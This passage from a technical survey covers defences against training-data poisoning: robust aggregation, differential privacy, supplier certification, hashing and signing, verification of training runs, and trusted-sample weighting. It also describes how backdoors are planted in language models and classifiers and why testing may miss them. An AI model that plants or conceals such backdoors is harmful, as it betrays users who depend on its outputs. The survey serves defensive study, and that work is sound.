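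Trimming discards high-loss examples, but methods designed to help minorities often give those examples more weight, as *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) points out. The extra weight would also strengthen planted examples.

An adversary can exploit a group's small size. Suppose a minority supplies 5% of the data and η is 1%. If the adversary makes all its examples look like they come from the minority, about one in six of the minority's examples is false. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that under malicious noise, an adversary can in some cases force any learner to be unfair by an amount proportional to η divided by the smaller group's share. More data doesn't help, and overall accuracy need not fall, so the harm could go unnoticed.

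A developer who knows which group each example belongs to can prevent much of the accidental harm. Roh and colleagues limited each group's share of the examples kept after trimming and gave underrepresented groups more weight. On COMPAS, when the false labels were not concentrated in one group, this reduced the disparity to 4.4 points, with an accuracy of 52.1%.

*Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) gives a method that limits how much corruption in one group can affect predictions for another. For every group on a list, the shift in the average prediction is limited by the amount of corruption inside that group, plus a small error. The method adjusts a trained model until its average prediction for each group matches the group's average label. On census data, it protected the groups without lowering accuracy. It doesn't help a group that an attacker targets directly, and it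 controls averages, not individual predictions.

Without group labels, no method can guarantee good accuracy for every group. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) argues that unless a classifier is perfect, the people it gets wrong could form a group, and its accuracy on that group would be zero.

Trusted data can help more than a better algorithm. FR-Train, an earlier method that Roh and colleagues tested on COMPAS, reached 62.0% accuracy with a clean validation set but 50.2% when that set had as many false labels as the training data.

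In distributed training, robust rules may reduce a whole institution's influence. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested them on three medical datasets, each split among four or six hospitals or regions. The median and similar rules gave the least influence to the contributors with the most unusual updates, who were not always the smallest contributors. On skin images, the largest centre held 53.4% of the data but got only about half the influence it would have had in a plain average. With no attackers, the coordinate-wise median lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 44.3%.

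Centred clipping, which shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on the same images. An attack by the largest centre lowered accuracy by 2.9 points with clipping and 8.5 points with plain averaging. But the benefit depends on the data. Among four hospitals predicting heart disease, average accuracy under attack was between 64.1% and 65.0% with the robust rules and 64.3% without them.

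### Guarantees that take too long to compute

Some guarantees have no known fast algorithm, even though the data contain enough information to achieve them. With clean data, linear programming can quickly find a halfspace that separates two classes. Once some labels are false, there may be no boundary that fits every example, so ERM involves selecting which examples to misclassify. The number of possible selections grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. Learners such as Blanc's leave this NP-hard search to an ERM oracle.

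The gap between fast and slow methods is smaller for robust averages. For Gaussian data, the fast filter's error is larger than the slow Tukey median's by a factor of order √log(1/η). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave evidence in 2017 that fast algorithms can't avoid this extra factor. They studied statistical-query algorithms, which work from slightly inaccurate averages over the data, such as the share of points beyond a given plane, rather than from individual examples. Many standard methods, including gradient descent, can work this way.

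In the lower-bound construction, the adversary shifts the mean along one hidden direction and adjusts the data so that the variance and other simple averages still look normal. A query provides almost no information unless it points close to the hidden direction, and in high dimensions there are exponentially many directions to try. No statistical-query algorithm can therefore achieve a smaller order of error than the filter under nasty noise in polynomial time. The bound doesn't rule out that other kinds of algorithm might do better. The practical loss is also small, since √log(1/η) is about 1.7 when η is 5%.

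For classifiers, the best way to reduce the running time is to assume more about the clean inputs. At an excess error of 10%, Klivans and colleagues prove a running time with an exponent of about 100 for halfspaces on Gaussian data, but only about 7 for a decision tree of size 100 on independent, evenly split yes-or-no features, again ignoring constants. They also show that on Gaussian inputs, if a statistical-query algorithm can efficiently learn a reasonable class of rules when only labels are corrupted, then an efficient algorithm also exists for corrupted inputs, though with a larger exponent.

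### Privacy as a defence, and its price

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a trained model. It requires randomized training in which changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. If A and B are datasets that differ in one record, M is the training algorithm and S is any set of possible results, then

Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^β · Pr[M(B) ∈ S] + δ,

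where β is the privacy budget, usually written ε, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers typically meet this condition by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise.

The same limit applies to a planted record, so privacy gives some protection against poisoning. But the protection weakens quickly as the attacker changes more records. For k changed records, we apply the inequality k times, so the factor becomes e^(kβ) when δ = 0. Suppose β is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data would misclassify a certain email with probability 1%. One changed record can raise this to at most 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 50, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If δ is positive, the δ terms accumulate too.

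Changing 250 documents is enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. Keeping the factor below e against that many changes would require a β of 0.004, and so far more noise than ordinary private training, where β is often around 1 or higher.

Even ordinary private training lowers accuracy. Feldman cites 2017 results in which it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Newer methods may lose less, but a strict limit on each record's influence always prevents memorization. With β = 1 and a negligible δ, training on a rare example that the model would otherwise label correctly 10% of the time can raise that rate to at most 27%. This helps explain why private training reduces accuracy most for poorly represented groups.

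Privacy and robustness conflict more directly when the workers don't trust the server. Each worker then has to add noise before sending its update. The noise makes honest updates differ more from one another, which gives a Byzantine worker more room to hide. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that for n workers with m examples each, of which b are Byzantine, and a model with d parameters, the error is at least of order

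d/(β²nm²) + (b/n) · 1/(β²m²) + (b/n) · G²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy alone, and the last is the cost of robustness alone, where G measures how much the honest workers' data differ. The middle term is the extra cost of having both.

For large models, the extra error can be negligible. The middle term is b/d times the first, so with 10 Byzantine workers and a million parameters, it is a hundred-thousandth of the error from privacy alone. Allouah and colleagues achieve this by choosing the n − b updates whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, then averaging them. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible groups, too many to check in practice. The known bounds for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians have an extra factor of d in the middle term.

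If the workers trust the server, privacy and robustness support each other instead of conflicting. The server can combine the original updates robustly and add noise only to the result. A robust result changes little when one record changes, so it needs less noise.

### Guessing the corrupted fraction

In distributed training, assuming too few Byzantine workers can make training diverge, while assuming too many only increases the error. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, calculated by how much. If a rule is designed for b̂ Byzantine workers, there are actually b, and b̂ is at least b, the smallest possible robustness coefficient κ is of order

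b̂/(n − b − b̂).

With 16 workers and 4 attackers, this is 0.5 if the server assumes 4 attackers and 1.4 if it assumes 7. A trimmed mean designed for 7 attackers drops 14 of the 16 values for each parameter.

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and a trimmed mean. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when the attackers sent random noise.

| Assumed attackers | None present, similar data | None present, very different data | Four present, similar data | Four present, very different data |
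|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

When the workers had similar data, assuming three attackers when there were four lowered performance by about 50 points. Assuming the maximum of seven when there were none lowered it by only 2 points with similar data, but by 22 with very different data. The cautious choice of always assuming that just under half the workers are attackers therefore reduces performance only slightly if the honest workers have similar data, but much more if they don't.

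Data can give a lower bound on η but not an upper bound. If the true rule belongs to the assumed family and the best-fitting rule in that family makes 30 mistakes on 1,000 examples, at least 3% of the examples must be corrupted. But even if one rule fits every example, an attacker may have relabelled all the examples on which that rule and the true one differ. Held-out data can't provide an upper bound either, since they may also be corrupted.

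A trusted validation set is the most direct remedy. The developer can train with several values of η and keep the model that does best on clean examples. This can improve average accuracy but won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the validation set. In federated learning, a representative validation set may be hard to get because it could resemble the private data that workers want to protect.

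### Comparing the methods

The table gives the main guarantee, assumption and cost of each family of methods.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal-error learners | Average error of at most η + ε under nasty noise | True rule in a known family, plus a trusted unlabelled sample | Needs an ERM oracle or well-behaved inputs |
| Gradient filters such as SEVER | Small gradient on clean data, with an error of order σ√η | Honest gradients vary by a limited amount | May discard small honest groups; weak guarantee for deep networks |
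| Trimmed loss | Proved mainly for linear regression with false outputs | Model fits false examples worse than honest ones | Drops hard examples, including those from minorities |
| Partition aggregation | Prediction unchanged by a stated number of changes | Attacker stays within that number | Lower accuracy and many models to run |
| Robust aggregation rules | Combined update close to the honest average | Fewer than half of workers are Byzantine | Error that grows with honest differences |
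| Differential privacy | Probability of any result changes by a limited factor | Very few corrupted records | Lower accuracy, especially on rare data |
| Multigroup methods | Corruption in one group barely shifts another's average prediction | Developer can list the groups | No protection for individual predictions |

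## What a provider can certify and how it can be checked

A developer can't confirm most of the assumptions in that table from the data alone, so it may have to rely on what its suppliers know. The value of a provider's certification depends on what it covers and what evidence comes with it.

### What the 2025 guidance recommends

The NSA's non-binding guidance recommends certification at three points in the supply chain. Curators, who assemble datasets, should be able to certify to the best of their ability that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. Developers of foundation models, which other companies adapt for their own uses, should certify that they trained on no data known to be compromised. Organisations that use other people's data or models should strongly consider requiring a formal certification to the same effect.

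A provider can truthfully certify that a corpus contains no known compromised data even if undetected planted documents remain, and a provider who never looked for them could sign the same statement. Suppose an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the provider's filter catches 90% of them. After deleting those, the provider can make this certification, but 250 planted documents are still in the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that 250 can be enough for a simple backdoor.

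The curators' version doesn't contain the word "known", but no one could keep its promise, because any large collection of web text contains inaccurate material. A curator could sign it only by relying on the phrase about best ability. The agencies also suggest, more modestly, that curators and model developers describe their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. This seems more useful because a customer can check it.

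### Four claims that need different evidence

A certification can contain any of four claims.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| This supplier provided the data | A digital signature made with the supplier's key | A signature that fails the check, or a stolen key |
| Nobody has changed the data since | A hash published at the time | A file whose hash doesn't match |
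| The supplier collected and filtered the data as described | Records, code, test results, an outside audit | A rerun of the filter that gives a different result, or data from an undeclared source |
| The data contain nothing malicious | Inspections and tests, none of them complete | One planted example |

Suppose a hospital buys 10,000 labelled scans. A valid signature and a matching hash show that these are the files the supplier signed. They don't show whether an annotator deliberately mislabelled 50 scans before the supplier signed them. Keeping records of who labelled each scan, and whether a second person checked it, makes deliberate mislabelling less likely. If the hospital later finds false labels by one annotator, it can use the records to find which other scans to check.

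Inspection can put an upper limit on how common visible errors are in a dataset, but it can't prove that the dataset contains nothing malicious. If experts check 300 scans picked at random and find no false labels, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are false. Planted text can be too rare for this to work. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.00016% of the documents were planted. At that rate, a reader would need to check about 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing even one planted document, and would then have to recognise it.

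### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, often 256 bits long. Changing one pixel of an image produces an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The agencies advise curators to publish a hash of every item, and users to recompute it after downloading and discard any item that doesn't match. This stops attackers from poisoning the dataset by buying a lapsed domain and replacing the images on it. It also rejects harmless changes, such as a website recompressing its images, so a dataset of web addresses shrinks as sites change. The check can't detect items that were poisoned before the curator hashed them, because their hashes will still match.

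A curator can also combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains for the whole dataset. For a billion documents, this takes 30 rounds. The curator can then prove that a document belongs to the dataset by revealing 30 hashes, without showing the other documents.

Suppliers add a digital signature because a hash alone doesn't show who published it. The supplier keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. It hashes the dataset and uses the secret key to compute a signature from the hash. The customer hashes the copy it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. A certificate authority, an organisation that both sides trust, confirms that the public key belongs to the supplier. Model signing applies the same steps to a file of model weights, so that users can tell whether they have the version the developer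 released.

The agencies recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. They also advise using quantum-resistant signatures, and point to two US standards published in 2024. A large enough quantum computer could derive the secret key from the public key in older, widely used signature schemes, which would let an attacker sign a poisoned dataset in the supplier's name. This risk matters especially for data that developers will reuse for many years.

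A supplier can record changes over time in an append-only log, where each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Whoever keeps the log could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest hash. The agencies recommend recording resized or cropped images as new entries and checking the database before every training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the database. The agencies accept that a supplier may sometimes need to delete old material, which a strict append-only log doesn't allow.

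Content credentials do something similar for a single photograph or video by attaching signed information about who made the file and how it was edited. As the agencies note, this information doesn't establish that the content is true, and an attacker can sign a misleading picture under a real name.

A bill of materials brings these records together by listing the datasets, earlier models and software that went into a product, ideally with a version number and hash for each. If researchers discover that a dataset is poisoned, a company can search its bills of materials for every model that used it, directly or through an earlier model. This makes a certification about "known" compromised data more useful, because the supplier can check it again whenever more compromised data is discovered. But both checks will miss a dataset that a supplier left off the list.

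### Proving what a model was trained on

Omissions are hard to detect when a company supplies only a finished model. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers usually make general, unverifiable claims about their training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes an efficient way to check such claims using a record of the training run.

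Before training, the developer hashes every example and combines the results into a seed,

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r),

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the examples, r is a random number that the developer chooses, and ∘ means joining the codes end to end. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Without this rule, a dishonest developer could claim to have started near the finished model, or craft examples that lead to it. With the rule, changing even one example changes the starting point and the whole order.

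The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and later gives the verifier these checkpoints, the data and the training code. The verifier recomputes the seed, then tests whether the model learned the declared examples when the developer claims it did. The test uses

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on example d,

where W is a checkpoint. Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on an example is 2.9, so M is 0.3. Choi and colleagues found that M is highest, on average, at the checkpoint right after the model trains on the example, and then declines. If the developer invented a checkpoint, this pattern is missing. The verifier also measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and retrains any stretch that looks suspicious.

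Excluding the retraining, checking 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, with 18 stretches of training between checkpoints, the method exposed a record stitched together from two different runs and one with invented checkpoints in between. It could also distinguish honest stretches from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

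Undeclared additions are harder to find because the verifier can't test examples it has never seen. It has to repeat part of the training run and compare the weights, allowing for small differences because no two runs on real hardware end with exactly the same weights. If the developer added data to half of the 18 stretches of the run, repeating five at random would miss all of them only about 1.5% of the time. With data added to just one stretch, the chance of missing it is 72%, unless the weights moved so far that the stretch stands out.

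In the experiments, adding 5% of data from another source to one stretch made it stand out. That is about 25 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contain only about 420,000. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and can't detect inserted backdoors, whether they come from extra data or from small changes to the weights. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training begins. Even a perfect method would show only that the developer used the declared data, so an honest developer whose data contains planted documents would pass every check.

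The verifier also has to see the data, code and weights, which companies may refuse to share. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raised the same concern about an earlier method of this kind. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem by letting a developer prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data used. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first publishes codes that commit it to specific data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as a check for a document that researchers have since identified as poisoned.

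These proofs are slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours, even though this form of fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model. Pretraining a large model takes far more steps and changes every parameter.

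Methods that need less computation prove less or require more trust. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to its claimed dataset without proving every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well a model performs on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has fixed the weights. The proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't cover the training data and would miss a backdoor unless the auditor's text contained the trigger. Trusted hardware, which runs the training in a protected part of a chip, is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but users then have to trust the chip's maker, as Xia and colleagues point out.

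### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

A customer who skips these checks and only tests the model it receives can't rule out a backdoor if the company that trained the model is dishonest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in 2022 in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own records, but the company might secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

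The first construction can add a backdoor to any model, using a digital signature. The altered model checks whether the less important digits of an input contain a valid signature and, if so, gives the answer the attacker wants. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, so no practical amount of testing will reveal the backdoor. However, someone who can read the model's code might notice the extra check.

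The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has the weights and the training data. It works for a method that builds classifiers from randomly drawn features. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained model. There is a preliminary version for neural networks with one hidden layer, but the method has not been shown to work for large language models.

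This second result also means that a certification could be true of every training example and still not rule out the backdoor, so verification has to cover the random numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, the company could prove it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly. Choi and colleagues' seed similarly prevents the developer from choosing the starting weights freely.

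A customer cannot reliably repair a suspect model. The signature backdoor can survive further training, and adding random noise to the inputs works only if the customer knows roughly how large a change activates the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk that it contains a backdoor.

Tests are more useful when the trainer is honest but an outsider has planted data. The outsider has much less control over the finished model than a trainer does, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by data poisoning are unlikely to be undetectable in their strict sense.

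### Law and standards

The European Union's AI Act has two relevant provisions for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 10, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to manage the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of their data. The data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 15(5), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components.

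Article 10 therefore deals mainly with how a provider collected and prepared the data, and Article 15(5) with defences against poisoning. Neither requires the provider to guarantee that the data contain no planted examples, and no provider could honestly do so.

Neither provision applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for assessing compliance. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the provisions will apply on the new dates even if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

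Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had to publish a summary of their training content, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The summary can show which kinds of sources a developer used, and therefore how easily strangers could have tampered with the data, but not whether anyone did.

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) compares the risks to AI data with existing controls from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Access controls, monitoring and encryption protect data from theft and unauthorised changes. But they don't adequately address planted examples or backdoors, because a poisoned document can arrive through an approved channel and then be stored securely. A company could therefore comply with a general security standard and still train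 on poisoned data. Sherman recommends that organisations also examine their suppliers' practices, an approach known as "Know Your Supplier".

### Objections to certification

Much training data has no curator who could certify it. The agencies concede this for web-crawled data, which has no trusted original to hash and no editor watching for malicious changes. A company that runs a crawler can still certify when it collected each page, that nobody has altered the archive since, and which filters it applied, but it can't vouch for what strangers wrote. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule also discards anything rare. The agencies advise organisations that can't examine web-crawled data properly not to use it until better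 infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

An employee with access to the signing key can sign poisoned data, and every check will pass. Requiring two people to sign each change would make this harder, and personal signatures in an append-only log would at least show who approved each one. A company that discovers one bad change could then review everything else the same person signed. Such a review doesn't help if the attacker has stolen a colleague's key, or if the person who keeps the log is also involved.

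Liability may make suppliers reluctant to certify anything important. A supplier that promises clean data could be liable for an attack it had no means of detecting, so its lawyers will insist on qualifiers like "known". It makes more sense to hold suppliers responsible for statements about their own conduct, such as which sources they used and which filters they ran, because a supplier can know these facts and an auditor can check them. The EU's new regulation takes a similar approach to the systems its AI Office supervises directly. The office can order companies to keep relevant data and documents, and companies can be fined for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

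Certification could also favour large companies that can afford lawyers and audits. Hashing and signing cost almost nothing, so even a volunteer project can show who published its data and that nobody has changed them. Audits and detailed records cost much more. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, the EU is reducing documentation requirements for companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue. Lighter paperwork is reasonable, but a small supplier's data can do as much harm as a large one's, since a few hundred documents may be enough for a backdoor. Small suppliers do often have the advantage of a dataset small enough for people to read.

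## Combining certified sources with robust algorithms

A supplier's certification affects training only once a developer turns it into something an algorithm can use. It can support an estimate of η, let a vote count suppliers instead of documents, identify a trusted reference sample, or help decide how much weight each source gets. Researchers have proved guarantees for algorithms of all these kinds and tested most of them. But they assumed that certain data, identities or corruption rates were reliable, and using a certification to justify that assumption is still only a proposal.

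### Estimating η source by source

Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples, 8,000 from certified suppliers and 2,000 from elsewhere. If 1% of the certified examples and 20% of the others are corrupted, 80 + 400 = 480 examples are corrupted and η is 4.8%. Dropping the uncertified examples would lower η to 1% and ERM's worst-case error from 9.6% to 2%. However, if every Portuguese email is among the dropped examples, the filter may do badly on Portuguese mail. The 2% bound applies only to mail like the certified examples, so it doesn't rule this out.

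Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, worked out when the more corrupted data are worth keeping. In their model, each example has its own known probability of corruption, and all clean examples come from one distribution. For estimating the mean of bounded data, the best achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor, proportional to the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

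1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of examples whose corruption probability is at most t. Discarding everything above the best threshold and averaging the rest achieves this. In the example, keeping only the certified data gives 1/8,000 + 0.01² ≈ 0.0002, while keeping everything gives 1/10,000 + 0.2² ≈ 0.04. The uncertified data would be worth adding only if the developer had fewer than about 25 certified examples.

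Extra data matter more when there is more to estimate. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the first term becomes d/N(t). With d = 2,000, the formula gives 0.25 for the certified data alone and 0.24 for all the data. The proven upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √d here, so this difference is too small to show which option is better.

The developer doesn't need exact rates, since estimates that are too low by at most a constant factor give the same guarantee up to a constant. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating the rates from past performance, which can show how often a supplier's annotators make mistakes but shows little about an attacker who has not yet struck. Certification can help more by ruling out a particular route of attack. For instance, if a curator's published hashes rule out later tampering through lapsed domains, the developer can set that route's contribution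 to η at zero.

### Counting providers instead of documents

Partition aggregation usually assigns each document to a part according to its content, so a provider with thousands of documents can have documents in every part. If the developer can verify who supplied each document, it can assign whole providers to parts instead, so that each provider influences only one model.

Suppose there are 50 parts, and 38 models label an email "spam" while 12 label it "legitimate". Each compromised provider can narrow the gap of 26 by at most two, however many documents it supplied, so the answer stays "spam" with up to 13 compromised providers if "spam" wins ties and up to 12 if it doesn't. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 added documents takes at least 500 models if an attacker can scatter them across the parts, but three models that agree are enough if all 250 come from one provider.

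*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved this guarantee for federated learning, where the workers are the providers. The server assigns each worker to a group by hashing its user ID, which the worker can't change after registering. In one test, the server divided 1,000 workers with similar collections of handwritten digits into 500 groups. With 100 malicious workers, certified accuracy was 81%, or 74% when the workers' collections differed more. A single model trained by ordinary averaging had a certified accuracy of zero with just one malicious worker.

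The method need not give the workers extra work, because each group's model converges in fewer rounds, but the server has to store and run 500 models. For language models, even 50 groups would mean much smaller models, because splitting 260 billion tokens 50 ways leaves each group enough data for about 260 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on all the tokens.

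An attacker who can invent providers defeats the scheme. In the 38–12 example, 14 changed votes are always enough to reverse the answer. The hash assigns accounts to groups at random, so an attacker would need about 23 fake accounts on average to reach 14 of the 38 groups that voted "spam". Cao and colleagues point out that one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones. Digital signatures don't prevent fake accounts, because anyone can generate more keys. The certifier therefore has to check that the providers are separate organisations.

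One dominant provider causes a different problem. Suppose a company supplies 60% of the data. If the developer puts all of that company's data in one part, most of the data influences only one vote in 50, and the other 49 models each train on less than 1% of the total. If the developer spreads it over 30 parts, one breach can change 30 votes, far more than the 13 that the margin allows. Wikipedia also fits this scheme poorly, since it would count as one provider even though thousands of strangers write it.

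### A small trusted sample

Voting by provider fails if most providers are corrupt, but a small sample of trusted data can make learning possible even then. *Learning from Untrusted Data*, by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, introduced this idea as semi-verified learning. The learner receives a large dataset, of which only a fraction α = 1 − η is honest, and a few verified examples from the honest distribution.

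If a quarter of the data are uncorrupted, list-decodable estimation can return a few candidate averages, at least one of them close to the true average, but it doesn't identify which one. Verified examples can be used to choose among them. In 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a single verified point typically lies 100 units from the true average, so it is a poor estimate. But measured along the line joining two candidates, the point is usually within 2 units of the true average, which is close enough to choose between candidates that are far apart. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified examples.

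For data with standard deviation at most σ in every direction, the best candidate's error is at most of order σ√(log(2/α)/α), where α is the fraction of the data that is honest. When α is 1/4, this is about 2.9σ, ignoring constants. Getting that close by averaging only verified examples would take about 1,200 of them.

The proofs are less useful for classification. For linear classifiers, the general bound is at least as high as the loss of a model with all parameters set to zero, so it guarantees nothing. Chaudhuri and colleagues also note that the errors in semi-verified learning typically don't shrink as the number of verified examples grows. For other learners, trusted data can help even without labels. In Blanc's analysis, unlabeled trusted data lower the best possible error under nasty noise from 1.5η to η.

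In federated learning, the server can use trusted data to judge the workers' updates. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, had the server collect about 100 clean examples and compute its own update g₀ from them in every round. It gives each worker's update gᵢ a trust score,

sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. An update in the same direction as the server's scores 1, and one at a right angle or beyond scores 0. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by their scores. An attacker who sends a huge update in the opposite direction therefore has no effect. An attacker who stays within 60 degrees of the server's direction gets a score of at least 0.5 but can't gain influence by sending a longer update.

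The team tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. The attacks included one designed specifically against FLTrust.

| Aggregation rule | Error without attack | Highest error under attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Krum | 54% | 90% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 96% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25% | 82% | 96% |
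| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 2% |

With 40% of workers running an attack designed against it, FLTrust was about as accurate on all six datasets in the study as ordinary averaging is without an attack. Its theorem holds for any number of malicious workers, because FLTrust uses the trusted sample rather than the majority to judge which direction is right. But the theorem requires a convex loss and trusted examples from the same distribution as the workers' data. Its error bound also grows with the number of parameters and shrinks only as the trusted sample grows, so with 100 trusted examples the bound is too loose to be informative for a neural network.

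The trusted sample has to be representative. On handwritten digits, when 40% of the sample showed the same digit, the error was at most 8% under any attack. When 80% did, one attack raised the error to 90%, no better than guessing. Ruan and colleagues analyze only rules that don't need trusted data, arguing that in practice the server often has no clean dataset. A hundred labelled digits are easy to collect, but a representative sample for a general-purpose language model would have to cover far more.

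### Weighting sources by agreement

A developer who receives whole datasets can compare each one with the trusted sample directly. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure disagreement by the discrepancy

dᵢ = max over h of |errᵢ(h) − err_T(h)|,

where errᵢ(h) is the share of source i's examples that the rule h gets wrong, and err_T(h) is the same for the trusted sample. Suppose a supplier has reversed all its labels. A rule that is wrong on 10% of the trusted examples will be wrong on about 90% of the supplier's, so the discrepancy is about 0.8 or more. For two classes, the developer can estimate it by flipping the labels of one dataset and training a classifier on both.

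The method chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimize

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The first term favours sources that agree with the trusted sample, and the second favours using as much data as possible. A very large λ amounts to merging everything, while λ = 0 puts all the weight on the closest source. The developer picks λ by testing different values on the trusted sample. If a supplier's data are private, the supplier can calculate its own discrepancy, ideally on trusted hardware that can prove it followed the procedure.

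One experiment trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of a product, using 100 trusted reviews of it and 100 reviews of each of 956 other products. The average error across all the products was 28.9% with weighting, 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% with everything merged. Three methods based on medians and one with a robust loss function, none of which used the trusted reviews to judge sources, had errors of 32.5% to 35.3%. Standardising each product's data separately before merging gave an error of 29.8%. The gain from weighting was small, and the experiment tested it against less relevant reviews, not against an attack.

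In a second experiment, the researchers split animal photographs into 60 groups of 500, trusted one group and corrupted some or all of the others, for instance by shuffling their labels or blurring the images. With 40 of the 59 untrusted groups corrupted, weighting was significantly more accurate than merging in 438 of 510 combinations of task and corruption, and never significantly worse. With all 59 corrupted, weighting did as well as training on the trusted group alone.

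None of these corruptions was designed to evade the method, and a targeted attack could easily evade it. If a supplier mislabels one bank's notices, which make up 0.1% of the supplier's emails, the supplier's discrepancy changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. With a trusted sample of 100 emails, chance alone causes differences of several points.

### Why whole corrupted sources are easier to handle

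Even without a trusted sample, knowing which source each example came from can help. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that if fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best rule in its family, given enough data from each source. No amount of data makes this possible when an adversary can corrupt a fixed fraction of a single dataset.

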